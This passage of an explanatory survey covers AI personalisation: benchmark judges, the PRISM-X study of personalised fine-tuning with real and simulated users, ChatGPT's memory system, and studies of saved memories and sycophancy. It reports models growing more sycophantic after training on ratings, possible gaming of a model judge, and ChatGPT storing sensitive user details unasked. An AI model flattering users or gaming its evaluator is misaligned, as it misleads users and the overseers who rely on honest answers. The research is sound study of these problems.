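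The judges in newer benchmarks have an easier task because they receive the preference in writing. PrefEval's judge, Claude 3 Sonnet, answers four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the answer violates the preference and whether it is helpful. Zhao and colleagues checked 200 of its verdicts by hand and found 5% wrong. LUNAR's judge rates how deep the personalisation goes. On a sample of 40 answers, it agreed with human annotators in 76.6% of comparisons, which Zhang and colleagues say is about as often as the annotators agreed with one another. But the annotators were judging on behalf of invented users, so the figure can't show whether the judge or the annotators were right. A language model seems fairly reliable at checking an answer against a written preference, but much less reliable at judging whether someone would like it. Balepur and colleagues found the same weakness when they compared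 such judges with real users.

Using the same model to reward and to judge answers adds a further problem. For the second PersonaMem, Jiang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to keep a running summary of each user. GPT-5 had generated the data, GPT-5-Chat supplied the rewards for free answers in training, and three copies of GPT-5-Chat judged the free answers in the test. The small model beat GPT-5-Chat by 9.6 percentage points on multiple choice, which needs no judge, and by 14.5 points on free answers. Some of the extra lead on free answers may come from learning to write answers that GPT-5-Chat rates highly.

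Agreement between two models is weak evidence too. GPT-5.5 generated much of the third PersonaMem, then checked the finished questions and passed 96.6% of them on average. Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with its verdicts 89.1% of the time, which is less than the 93% expected from two judges that each passed 96.6% of questions at random.

### What invented histories leave out

The users in the first PersonaMem announce their preferences, explain why they change them and mention every important event. The third version is based on real activity, about a million reactions to social media posts over 30 days, and only about 5% of the signals are explicit, such as a like or a comment. In almost 64% of cases the user skipped the post, perhaps because they disliked it or perhaps because something interrupted them. Of the 1,554 interests that Jiang and colleagues followed, 77% persisted, 13% faded, 8% grew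 and the rest were short bursts. A month is too short to show how tastes change over the years, but a benchmark full of sudden reversals may be testing something fairly rare.

Even these users are partly invented. To protect privacy, the underlying data set pools the records of about ten people with similar interests and draws each "user" from the pool. This preserves the general pattern of behaviour but may remove the unusual combinations that distinguish one person from another. GPT-5.5 then wrote the users' messages, conversations and personalities. It kept a lasting preference only if many separate reactions supported it, which filters out accidental clicks but also anything important revealed only once or twice.

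LUNAR gives a rough measure of the errors a model makes when it invents behaviour freely. Zhang and colleagues compared how much real and generated users spent on each occasion, using a measure that is 0 when two distributions are identical. Two groups of real users differed by 0.037. Generated users differed from real ones by 0.330 without the real logs as a guide and by 0.105 with them.

Even with more realistic records, these benchmarks would have no real user to say whether an answer was welcome. The designers decide which preference should matter for a request, and a model loses points for ignoring it, even when ignoring it is sensible. A real Ingrid might want a full explanation for once, or be unsettled that the assistant remembers her knee. In PRISM-X, which compares simulated users with the people they represent, those people can answer such questions themselves.

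## PRISM-X: personalised models judged by the people they were built for

PRISM's 1,500 participants rated chatbots' answers in late 2023. Almost two years later, *PRISM-X* brought back 530 of them to talk to models trained on those ratings, including one that adapted to each participant. It also repeated the experiment with simulated users in place of the participants.

### The people and their ratings

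The participants in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) came from around the world but all spoke English. Each answered a survey and wrote a short instruction on how an AI model should behave. They then held six conversations: two on any subject, two about their values and two on something controversial.

Up to four models answered each opening message. The participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a number from 1 to 100 that the participant did not see. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two answers at each later turn. This produced 68,371 rated answers in 27,172 turns, or about 18 turns per person. In roughly 70% of the turns, both answers came from the same model. Such answers tend to be similar, so choices between them probably reveal less about the participant's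 taste.

Kirk and colleagues told the models to stay within 50 words, to reduce the burden on participants and to keep length from affecting the ratings. The study included census-matched samples from Britain and the United States, but the full sample is disproportionately white, Western and educated.

Between 2023 and September 2025, the share of returning participants who used language models every day rose from 5% to 32%. Their stated preferences changed much less: 92% agreed that the instructions they had written in 2023 still represented what they wanted. Nearly half edited the text when invited to, though mostly in small ways. This stability matters because the models had learned from the 2023 data.

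### Four models

Each participant compared four models without knowing which was which.

- The base model was Llama 3.1 8B, as Meta released it.
- The pooled model was the same Llama after ordinary direct preference optimisation (DPO) on everybody's choices.
- The personal model was the same Llama after P-DPO, which uses the same choices but also takes into account who made them.
- The prompted model was an unmodified Llama with a description of the user in its prompt. Participants were randomly assigned the 8B model or a larger one with 70 billion weights. The description contained either demographic facts alone or those facts together with the person's own instruction and a profile summary by GPT-4o.

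### How DPO and P-DPO work

Preference fine-tuning usually aims for high rewards without moving the model too far from its starting point, π₀. A constant β sets the penalty for moving. For any reward r, the best compromise is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore raises the probability of answers with high rewards. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which uses this relation in reverse. The change in an answer's probability implies a reward:

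r(x, y) = β ln( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β ln Z(x).

The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. The term with Z(x) is the same for both answers and cancels out, which leaves the loss

−ln σ( β d ), where d = ln( π(chosen) / π₀(chosen) ) − ln( π(rejected) / π₀(rejected) ).

Before training, d is 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one. Then d = 0.69 + 0.69 = 1.39. With β at 0.5, as in *PRISM-X*, the loss falls to 0.41.

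Ordinary DPO does not account for who made each choice. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes P-DPO, which adds information about the user as "soft tokens". A language model turns each token of text into a vector before processing it. A soft token is a vector that is learned directly during training, so it need not correspond to any word. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) used soft tokens to adapt a frozen model to a task. For models with billions of weights, this worked about as well as training all of them. TAP-PER's eight vectors per user work the same way.

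The personal model puts ten soft tokens in front of the request. In this Llama model each one has 4,096 numbers, and 18 turns of ratings are far too few to learn 40,960 numbers for each person. P-DPO therefore builds each user embedding from ten shared blocks:

e(u) = w₁(u) V₁ + … + w₁₀(u) V₁₀.

Each block V contains ten vectors, one for each soft token. Training jointly learns the blocks and a LoRA adapter, which all users share, and ten weights w(u) for each user, so two users' models differ only in those ten weights. PReF and LoRe also describe a person by a few weights, but use them to compute a weighted sum of rewards. Here the weights change the language model's input, so the answer can depend on them in more complicated ways.

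The loss has two parts:

−α ln σ( β d(u) ) − (1 − α) ln σ( β d(0) ).

The first uses the named user's soft tokens to calculate d. The second uses a generic user's, and α, also 0.5 here, sets the balance between the two. Suppose Ingrid chooses the plain list of steps for descaling a kettle, while most people prefer the explanation. d might be 2 with her soft tokens and −1 with the generic ones. The loss is then 0.5 × 0.31 + 0.5 × 0.97 = 0.64. Her choice pulls both her own embedding and the generic one towards lists of steps, but other people's choices pull the generic one back. The generic embedding ends up representing what most users like, and the system uses it for anyone who has given no ratings.

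Li and colleagues first tried P-DPO on ten people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. They relabelled the data so that seven of the ten always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter. The trained model wrote long summaries for the seven and nothing at all for the three, although the training data contained no empty summaries. Li and colleagues count this as a success, because the shortest possible answer has the highest reward for someone who always prefers the shorter one. But an empty answer would be useless to Ingrid. Her choices would show the model whether she prefers longer or shorter answers, but not what length she wants.

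### What the participants preferred

Each participant completed four rounds. Three used PRISM's conversation types, and the fourth was about emotional wellbeing, which the training data did not cover. In each round the participant typed one message, saw all four models' answers side by side and picked a favourite. They then talked to the models for at least two minutes, ranked and rated them, and stated the most they would pay for a hypothetical weekly subscription.

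| Model | Favourite first answer | Rating (0–100), against base | The same, adjusted for length | Weekly price, against base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal fine-tuning | 31.8% | +5.78 | +3.26 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled fine-tuning | 28.5% | +4.33 | +2.54 | +$0.33 |
| Base | 22.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Profile prompting | 17.7% | −3.61 | −1.96 | −$0.22 |

Personal fine-tuning came first on every measure, but pooled fine-tuning achieved three quarters of its improvement in ratings without using anyone's identity, leaving a gap of 1.46 points out of 100. The rankings imply that a participant would prefer the personal model to the base model in 59% of comparisons and to the pooled model in 51%, though the margin of error for the second figure includes 50%. Liu Leqi, who co-wrote *PRISM-X*, also helped invent P-DPO, so the small gap was not found by a rival team.

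Even the 1.46-point gap may be too high. About 7% of conversations contained an error message in place of an answer, and the pooled model had the most. The main analysis corrects for the errors statistically. When the researchers instead dropped every round that contained an error, the pooled model's advantage over the base rose to 5.55 points and the personal model's to 6.23, a gap of 0.68. When they dropped every participant who had seen an error, the gap was 0.41.

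Pooled fine-tuning may do well because most people like similar things in an answer. It can also adapt to users indirectly, through the subjects they raise. If people who ask about religion tend to like a certain kind of answer, the pooled model can learn to answer questions about religion that way. Many participants may have raised the same subjects in 2025 as in 2023, which would have helped the pooled model. Using a different method, Eldagla and colleagues also found no reliable benefit from personal weights on PRISM.

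The result is weaker evidence against prompting than it looks. The personal model was fine-tuned and the prompted one was not, and the two also represent the user differently. The pooled model's score suggests that most of the personal model's lead comes from fine-tuning. Adding a profile to the pooled model's prompt would have been a fairer test, but nobody tried it. When prompted, the larger Llama also scored about six points lower than the smaller one, while the type of description made no clear difference. A more capable model seems unlikely to make worse use of a profile in general, so something about these particular prompts may have caused the drop.

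Participants also rated how likely it was that each model knew their preferences. They rated the pooled model 5.5 points higher than the base, although it had no information about them. The prompted model, which was given their profile, scored 3.9 points lower than the base. People apparently take an answer they like as a sign that the model knows them. In the first round, the answer they liked best was also the one they found most personalised in 79% of cases.

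### Longer answers

The two fine-tuned models' first answers were about 355 characters long, compared with 306 for the base model and 262 for the prompted model. All four had instructions to write around 50 words. Presumably, PRISM's participants had favoured the longer of two short answers, and the fine-tuned models learned to write longer ones as a result.

An extra 100 characters in the first answer multiplied its odds of being the favourite by 1.57, so the study repeated its main analyses with length held constant. Before this correction, participants were 1.46 times as likely to pick the personal model's first answer as the base model's, and 1.31 times as likely to pick the pooled model's. After it, these figures fell to 1.14 and 1.02. In the rankings after the full conversation, the personal and pooled models became equal, each 1.19 times as likely as the base model to come first. The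 gap in ratings halved to 0.72 points. The prompted model's disadvantage disappeared from the choices and rankings, but about half of it remained in the ratings.

The researchers take the personal model's remaining lead over the base model as a sign that adapting to individuals does more than lengthen answers. The first-answer result weakly supports this, since the pooled model kept almost no lead there. But the pooled model kept as much of a lead as the personal model in the rankings, so the rankings don't support it.

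Correcting for length is imperfect. A longer answer may be better because it contains something useful, and holding length constant then removes a real benefit. In a full conversation, people may also write more to a model because they already like it, and the model then writes more in response. This second problem doesn't affect the first answers.

### Flattery and friendliness

To see what else fine-tuning had changed, the researchers used GPT-5.4 to score the conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits. They then estimated how much each trait contributed to the participants' ratings, holding the other traits and length constant.

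| Trait | Change after fine-tuning | Rating points for each extra point of the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Specific, concrete content | +0.46 | +4.88 |
| Sycophancy | +0.50 | +2.25 |
| Relationship-seeking | +0.63 | +1.11 |
| Taking a clear position | −0.11 | none |

Relationship-seeking means acting like a friend, for example by claiming shared experiences. If these associations are causal, the rise in specificity increased ratings by about 2.2 points, the rise in sycophancy by 1.1 and the rise in relationship-seeking by 0.7. Participants therefore seem to have rewarded flattery, but less than useful detail.

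These changes are averages over both fine-tuned models, so they are evidence about training on people's choices, not about personalisation itself. When a user became more agreeable during a conversation, the fine-tuned model's next reply tended to be more sycophantic, which in turn made the user slightly more agreeable. The study took less than an hour per person, so it can't show whether people would still like these models after months of use. User data stored in a model's memory can increase sycophancy even without fine-tuning.

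### The same experiment with simulated users

The researchers also told GPT-4o to act as each participant, based on that person's demographic details, written instruction and description of their values. In one version, the simulated user read the participant's four real conversations and ranked the models. In the other, it held its own conversations with the models before ranking them. The second version is closer to how developers usually test a method when they have no real users.

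The study measures agreement by Kendall's tau. Four models form six pairs, and

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / 6.

Suppose a participant ranks the four models in the order personal, pooled, base, prompted, and the simulated user swaps the first two. The rankings agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so Kendall's τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Random rankings average 0. As a benchmark, the study also compared each participant's ranking with the order implied by the ratings they gave a moment later.

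| | Simulated user, real conversations | Simulated user, own conversations | Participants | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau with the participant's ranking | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.57 | 0 |
| Same favourite model | 40.1% | 32.3% | 68.8% | 25% |
| Ranks the first-listed model top | 33.8% | 44.9% | 24.1% | 25% |

A tau of 0.11 means ordering a pair correctly about 56% of the time. Even the participants ordered pairs the same way in both measurements only about 78% of the time, and they would probably have been less consistent if the second measurement had come a week later.

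The simulated users did much better when averaged over everybody. Their estimates of each model's popularity correlated with its real popularity at 0.98 or higher, though a high correlation is not hard to achieve with only four models. The simulated users that had their own conversations ranked all four models correctly, while those that read the real conversations swapped the personal and pooled models.

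The averages can be right even when the individual judgements are poor, because the errors cancel out. Suppose half of a group prefers concise answers and half prefers detailed ones. A simulator that guesses each person's preference by tossing a coin would predict an even split, which is correct for the group. But if a personalised model gave everyone the kind they prefer and a rival gave everyone the other kind, real users would choose the personalised model every time, while the simulator would choose it only half the time.

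GPT-4o also favoured long, specific and sycophantic answers about as strongly as the participants did, which helps it match their preferences on average but not tell one person from another. Its preference for whichever model came first in its prompt added more noise. The study randomised the order, so this bias largely cancelled out in the averages, but it could decide the result of a test with a fixed order.

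The simulated users also conversed differently from the participants. They tended to bring up safe policy questions such as universal basic income and remote work, whereas the participants also discussed abortion, Israel and Palestine, and recent news. The simulated users wrote polished messages, heaped praise on the assistant and tended to recite details of their own profiles, while the participants wrote informally and often in fragments. The simulated users also resembled one another far more than the participants did, especially on emotional wellbeing.

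The models were more sycophantic, more specific and much more opinionated with simulated users than with real people. When a simulated user became more sycophantic, the model became less so in its next reply, whereas with participants it became more so. A test with simulated users could therefore miss the way sycophancy escalates between a model and a real person.

P-DPO illustrates the risk of relying on such tests. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o play 70 PRISM participants and judge 256 turns. P-DPO won 65% of comparisons with ordinary DPO when it used ratings but no written description of the user, as in *PRISM-X*. Real participants' rankings in *PRISM-X* imply a win rate of 51%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Li and colleagues counted a tie as a win for both sides and used an earlier Llama model. They had also obtained 51% themselves in a smaller test with 20 users.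 Still, someone who saw only the 65% figure would have expected personalisation to bring a much larger benefit than participants reported.

A large win with simulated users is therefore reasonable evidence that one system is better than another for people in general, but it is weak evidence that the system has adapted to individuals, which is what most papers on personalisation use it to show. GPT-4o is now an old model, and the researchers gave it only a short description of each person. Newer simulators, some trained on real users' behaviour, may do better, but their developers would need to show this for individuals as well as averages.

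### How far the result carries

The finding that personal fine-tuning adds little applies to a small model trained on about 18 turns per person. The answers came from 2023 models and were at most about 50 words, which left little room for people to differ over structure, depth or how much to explain. More data on longer answers might reveal larger differences. The participants also judged everything in one session, and those who returned after two years may not be typical of the original 1,500.

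The comparison with prompting is even more limited, because the researchers did not optimise their prompts and expect prompting to work better with frontier models, which are far more capable than either Llama. Their result is most relevant to someone running a small open model on a tight budget, because ten soft tokens take much less computing than a written profile of 175 to 581 tokens.

Other studies with real users are smaller. Shenfeld and colleagues measured a 67% win rate for PReF but did not compare its answers with ones chosen for the average volunteer. In *PRISM-X*, adding that comparison reduced the personal model's win rate from 59% to 51%.

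Personalisation did better in an early trial by Balepur and colleagues, where all five participants preferred a personalised literature report to one from the generic system it was built on. However, the participants had chosen the changes from a list of proposals, so the report followed explicit requests as well as an inferred profile.

The later interviews with 21 researchers produced some objections that only the user could raise. People rejected statements in their profiles that were accurate but unimportant to them, and turned down sensible proposals because they doubted that the system could carry them out. Some also trusted the system too much. The reports highlighted the passages that responded to each request, and when nothing was highlighted, some users concluded that no relevant research existed, when the system had actually made a mistake.

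### Asking and inferring

At the end of the session, the *PRISM-X* participants rated six ways of personalising a model. For each, they scored from 0 to 100 how useful it would be, how much control it would leave them and how comfortable they would feel with it.

| The model uses | Usefulness | Control | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions from the user | 77 | 74 | 77 |
| The user's ratings of answers | 74 | 70 | 75 |
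| The full chat history | 71 | 58 | 62 |
| Age, gender or education | 64 | 58 | 60 |
| Mood, personality or mental health | 56 | 47 | 47 |
| Facial expressions or eye movements | 41 | 34 | 32 |

The first two methods, which ask the user, averaged 74.2, while the other four, which infer preferences without explicit input, averaged 52.5. The choice of methods exaggerates this difference, because few people would welcome a camera that tracks their eyes. Without the last two rows, the inferring methods average about 62. The participants had also just spent most of an hour rating answers, which may have made rating seem more natural to them than it would to other people.

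People will put effort into telling a system about themselves, but they want to do it only once. The researchers Balepur and colleagues interviewed spent around 45 minutes reviewing and correcting their profiles, and several then wanted even more control. But users in the same project disliked tools that ask follow-up questions before every report, because they had to explain their needs again each time. One wanted a system to learn about them once and then use what it learned.

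A chat history spares people that effort, because they produce it by using the chatbot. Participants scored chat history almost as high for usefulness as their own ratings of answers, but about 12 points lower for control.

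## ChatGPT memory: personalisation in a mass product

ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and its memory feature relies more and more on their chat histories. The first version kept a list of short notes. The current one reads old conversations in the background and turns them into a profile of the user. People have to repeat themselves less, but they can no longer see everything the system may use.

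### From a list of notes to a profile

OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the announcement of the current system, describes three versions.

| | Saved memories (April 2024) | Saved memories and chat history (April 2025) | Dreaming V3 (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a write | Something in the current conversation | The same, plus a background process that reads past chats | Mainly the background process |
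| What the system stores | A list of short entries | The list, plus material drawn from many chats | A prose profile, which the system keeps revising |
| What can reach the prompt | The entries | The entries and relevant material from past chats | Relevant parts of the profile, past chats, files and connected apps |
| What the user can see and change | Every entry | Every entry, and a switch for the use of chat history | A summary, which the user can correct, and some of the sources behind an answer |

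*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) uses users' own data to explain how the first version works. ChatGPT can call software tools while it answers, and one of them, named "bio", stores, updates and deletes notes about the user. If a user asks for gentle exercises after a knee operation, the model may send the tool an entry such as "User is recovering from a knee operation". The tool replies "model set context updated", which suggests that the entry becomes part of the text the model starts from in later chats.

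ChatGPT writes these entries only during a conversation. If it makes no new note when Ingrid reports in September that her knee is fine, the March entry stays on the list. OpenAI compares this version to someone who takes a few notes and forgets everything else.

The background process, which OpenAI calls dreaming, can combine evidence from several conversations. Ingrid's "Too long" in April might not have led to a note by itself, but together with "Steps only" in October it indicates a lasting preference. In the 2025 version, this process supplemented the saved entries because it did not work well enough alone. OpenAI's help page on that version's two settings, *How does "Reference saved memories" work?*, advised people to use saved memories for anything they always wanted ChatGPT to keep in mind.

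In the 2026 version, the whole system is built on dreaming. It produces connected prose under headings such as work, hobbies and travel, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*. The result resembles the profile summaries that Richardson and colleagues stored in advance, but the system also revises the text as time passes. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026". If the user had cancelled the trip without telling ChatGPT, this revision would replace an outdated plan with a false statement about the past.

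OpenAI also cut the computing needed to run dreaming for free users to about a fifth, which made the new version affordable to offer them. Some users can still switch back to the list.

The profile is only one of the sources ChatGPT can use. OpenAI's current help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, also lists past chats, uploaded files, the user's written instructions and connected apps such as Gmail, though availability depends on the user's plan and region. ChatGPT searches for relevant material when doing so is likely to improve the answer, and it may use what it finds to word a web search. If the profile wrongly describes Ingrid as a vegetarian, a search for restaurants may leave out steakhouses before the model starts writing its answer.

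Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini also have memory features. According to AI Tool Briefing's *ChatGPT Memory Just Got a Major Overhaul*, Claude's relies more on entries that users manage themselves, and Gemini's personalisation draws on the user's Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube. This is a second-hand account from June 2026, and either product may have changed since.

### OpenAI's three tests

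OpenAI tests whether ChatGPT carries facts forward, follows preferences and stays current.

In its example of the first, someone asks what they need to buy to use automatic flash metering with "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, ChatGPT lists the kinds of parts required and leaves the user to check which ones fit. With memory, it names the user's camera, housing and two types of flash, and recommends a trigger for one of the flashes. It also warns that probably no single trigger provides automatic metering for both. An answer counts as correct if it uses the relevant facts properly.

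The second test covers standing instructions, such as "don't bring up Stan again", and personal constraints, such as a vegetarian diet. It also covers preferences the user has only implied. Someone who mentions living near San Francisco, for example, will usually want local suggestions.

For the third, OpenAI gives the example of a user who has returned from Singapore and asks for a takeaway that is still open. If its memory is outdated, ChatGPT lists places open in Singapore, where it is 5:19 on Sunday morning. An updated memory lets it suggest restaurants near the user's home in California, where it is still Saturday.

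OpenAI published the scores as charts. The figures below come from reports by The Decoder, Windows Report (*OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*) and Rocky (2026, *ChatGPT Memory Gets a Major Upgrade*).

| Test | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying facts forward | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying current | unconfirmed | 52.2% | 75.1% |

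AI Tool Briefing gives the missing score as 9.4%. This figure is doubtful because the other reports don't include it and the same article wrongly says that OpenAI published no 2025 score for this test.

The large gains are reasonable evidence that the new version handles these tasks better than the old ones. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from memory itself, because OpenAI does not state whether the same language model wrote the answers for all three versions. If the newer versions used newer models, those models may have made better use of the same information.

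Tests by other researchers support at least the change from separate facts to a revised profile. In the third PersonaMem, GPT-5.5 handled expired preferences much better with a written summary than with Mem0's separate facts.

The percentages don't indicate how often memory helps in ordinary use. OpenAI chose the prompts, and did not report in its announcement how many there were or how the answers were graded. All the examples are requests for which memory ought to matter. A system that brought up personal facts in every answer could do well on such a test. But many requests need no personal information, and Liu and colleagues found that adding it can make the answer worse. A test that measured this problem would have to include requests that are best answered without the profile.

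OpenAI's own demonstration shows how hard it is to judge whether memory is used well. Asked to plan a few free days in Singapore, ChatGPT with memory begins by listing the user's "known constraints", including a liking for wildlife photography and a need for strong air conditioning. OpenAI presents this as a success, but the same opening would probably lose points on the third PersonaMem, which penalises reciting remembered details. The plan suits the user better than the generic one. It gives a whole day to wildlife parks and makes food markets a low priority because the user dislikes cramped seating. But both plans start at Gardens by the Bay.

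An A/B test could measure whether people with the new memory complete more of their tasks, correct ChatGPT less often or turn the feature off. It could also show whether memory makes the answers more sycophantic. OpenAI released the system in stages, first to paying users in the United States and then more widely, so it could have given some users early access at random and compared them with the rest. It may well have done so, but the announcement doesn't include any results from such a test.

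### What ChatGPT saved about 65 people

Dash and colleagues examined the notes ChatGPT had saved about real users. They recruited 80 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each had used ChatGPT for at least 90 days and held at least 100 conversations. The participants obtained their data from OpenAI under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and donated it to the study. The researchers searched the data for the bio tool's confirmations and found 2,050 entries belonging to 65 of the participants.

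The study appeared in February 2026, so its data predate Dreaming V3. It also covers only saved entries, not what the background process had inferred from chat histories.

To find out who had initiated each entry, Dash and colleagues searched the user's message for expressions such as "remember", "store" and "add to memory". Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed such a request, and ChatGPT created the rest without one. The search may have missed some requests, because the expressions listed in the paper are all English and 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages. But even if it missed as many as it found, ChatGPT would still have created more than 90% of the entries without being asked.

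This finding conflicts with OpenAI's older help page, which defined saved memories as details "you have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember". The current page adds that ChatGPT may save details as useful context, which fits the data much better.

GPT-4o then labelled the contents of the entries.

| Type of information | Share of entries | Share of participants with at least one such entry |
|---|---|---|
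| Personal data as the GDPR defines it | 28% | 91% |
| Specially protected data, such as health or religion | 7% | 54% |
| Psychological information | 52% | 97% |

The first figure is probably too low under the GDPR, which counts any information relating to an identifiable person as personal data. The entry "User likes Nirvana" contains no name, but OpenAI stores it in an account that usually belongs to someone it can identify. GPT-4o seems to have classified each entry mostly in isolation, and many of the entries it selected contained a name.

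The specially protected data are more troubling. Under OpenAI's policy, ChatGPT should not store sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user asks. About 140 of the 2,050 entries (7%) contained specially protected data, but the search found only 84 requests to save anything at all. If the labels and the search are roughly right, ChatGPT must have saved at least 50 or so of these entries without a request. The labels are not very reliable, however. On a sample of 100 entries, GPT-4o agreed with the researchers 74% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 88% of the time.

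Most of the psychological information is less intrusive than it sounds. Dash and colleagues sorted it into categories that psychologists use to study how people understand each other's minds, such as emotions, beliefs and intentions. Of the entries with any psychological content, 73% contained a desire, a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals, which a personalised assistant can hardly work without. Other entries were far more intimate. One recorded a user's fear of failure, particularly in major career decisions. Another recorded that a user relied heavily on ChatGPT's advice because of limited access to doctors and a lack of money.

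### Whether the notes were accurate

Dash and colleagues report that 84% of the entries were directly grounded in what the user had told ChatGPT. But the 84% is the average share of an entry's words that also appear somewhere in the user's history, including earlier memories, so it measures grounding only indirectly. Common words count as matches, and a longer history contains more words to match. When the researchers compared each entry only with the message that had triggered it, the average fell to 47%.

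In a second, more informative test, GPT-4o read the user's history and judged whether each entry followed from it. It classed 77% of entries as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. On a sample of 50 entries, it agreed with the researchers about 94% of the time. Some of the unsupported entries may have been correct, since GPT-4o could not see users' uploaded files.

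The weakly supported entries are reasonable guesses stored as facts. One person asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana." This is probably true, but the person may have been choosing music for someone else. The request that led to Ingrid being recorded as a vegetarian is ambiguous in the same way. The entry "User is planning a vegetarian menu" would follow from her message and pass this test, but a later answer might still treat the diet as hers.

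The test also can't detect what ChatGPT failed to save. The conversations that produced the 2,050 entries contained 22,971 messages, so fewer than one in ten led to an entry.

### Inspecting the profile

In the first version, Ingrid could open a list and read every entry. The new memory summary is easier to read, but OpenAI says it may omit details that are less relevant or unsuitable for a summary. ChatGPT can also show sources, such as an old chat or an email, below an answer, but these may not include everything that influenced it. Users can ask ChatGPT what it remembers, but a language model writes that reply too, and it may be incomplete or wrong.

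Ingrid might therefore find nothing about vegetarianism in her summary and still get recipes without meat, because ChatGPT had used the chat from January. She could find the cause if the sources listed that chat, but otherwise she would have to guess.

A user can correct the summary by typing in a text field or highlighting a passage. This is much easier than correcting an adapter, but it may not change the chats the system used to write the summary.

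### Why deleting a chat may not be enough

The same fact can exist in several places, and each of ChatGPT's controls affects only some of them.

| What the user does | What changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to the information less | The original chat, file or email |
| Deletes a chat | The chat goes | Possibly a saved memory created from it |
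| Deletes a saved memory | ChatGPT stops using the entry | Mentions in old chats, and possibly a log for up to 30 days |
| Turns off the use of chat history | OpenAI schedules what it derived from past chats for deletion within 30 days | The chats and the saved memories |
| Selects "Delete and turn off memory" | The remembered information in the summary goes | Past chats |
| Disconnects an app | ChatGPT loses access to it | Chats that already used its content |

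If Ingrid deletes only the January chat, a saved entry that calls her a vegetarian can survive, because OpenAI stores saved memories separately from chats. If she deletes only the entry, the background process may draw the same conclusion from the chat again. OpenAI therefore advises users to delete both, and to remove the information from the summary, uploaded files and connected apps. If she turns memory off and later turns it back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from the chats that are still there.

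An inference is harder to remove than a quoted fact because it may have no single source. Ingrid's profile might include a preference for short answers that the system inferred from her messages in April and October. Deleting the April chat would weaken the support for this inference but not make it false. A system could record which chats support each statement and recheck the statement when one of them is deleted. OpenAI doesn't say whether ChatGPT does this, only that deletions can take time to reach memory.

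Training creates another copy that the user can't inspect. If the "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on, OpenAI may use a personal account's chats and remembered information to improve its models. Deleting a chat does not reverse training that has already used it.

Courts can also prevent deletion. In May 2025 a US federal judge in the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve all ChatGPT logs, including those users had deleted. The order lasted until the end of September, according to razomua.media's *ChatGPT Now "Dreams" in the Background*.

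It is easier to keep information out of memory in the first place. Temporary chats neither create nor update memories, and the user can choose at the start whether the chat may use existing ones. If the user later saves the chat, it becomes an ordinary chat and can contribute to the profile.

Dash and colleagues suggest rewording messages before sending them. Their tool, Attribution Shield, uses open models to predict what ChatGPT would save and to propose a version that reveals less about the user. "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" In a test on about 36 messages, GPT-4o rated at least 94% of the new versions as less revealing. The answers remained useful in around nine cases out of ten, so the personal details apparently contributed little to most of them.

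The researchers designed the tool around saved entries, so it may protect people less well from a system that reads whole histories. Five impersonal questions about quitting cannabis still suggest that the user smokes it. Rewording also removes information that ChatGPT could use to help. If Ingrid had asked for "exercises after a knee operation" without saying the operation was hers, ChatGPT might well have ignored her knee when she later asked for a running plan.

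## Two weeks of real conversations: how user data changes the answers

A running plan should take account of Ingrid's knee, but some answers should be the same no matter who asks. If she was unkind to a friend, knowing her well gives an assistant no reason to deny it. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people's real chat histories change such answers.

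Thirty-eight students at American colleges used a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini for two weeks in place of their usual one. Each had a single continuous conversation, averaging 90 queries and about 34,000 tokens, on topics ranging from statistics to dinner. The researchers then gave several models the same new questions, with and without a student's conversation in the prompt.

### Two kinds of mirroring

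Jain and colleagues define agreement sycophancy as excessively mirroring a user's positive self-image, through answers that are too agreeable or flattering. They define perspective sycophancy as excessively mirroring the user's viewpoint. A model can do this without praising the user, for example by explaining tax policy to a conservative in conservative terms.

To measure agreement, the researchers took ten stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing ones where readers had decided that the writer did. In one, the writer left a friend who had no visa in an airport for 17 hours and went to a free hotel. ChatGPT shortened each story into a question ending with a version of "Was I wrong?". An answer counted as sycophantic if GPT-4o, acting as judge, found not even a mild suggestion that the user had done anything wrong. GPT-4o's judgement matched that of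 the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

But the Reddit readers had judged longer stories, and some of the short versions hardly make the user look guilty. In one, a person wanted to leave a Super Bowl party when the game was already decided and less than two minutes remained. The changes between conditions are therefore more informative than the overall rates.

The study measured perspective by having two models each explain a policy the US government could adopt on topics such as immigration and healthcare. Participants saw one explanation written with their chat history and one written without it, in random order, and rated on a four-point scale how closely each matched their political views.

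### More agreement, and not only from user data

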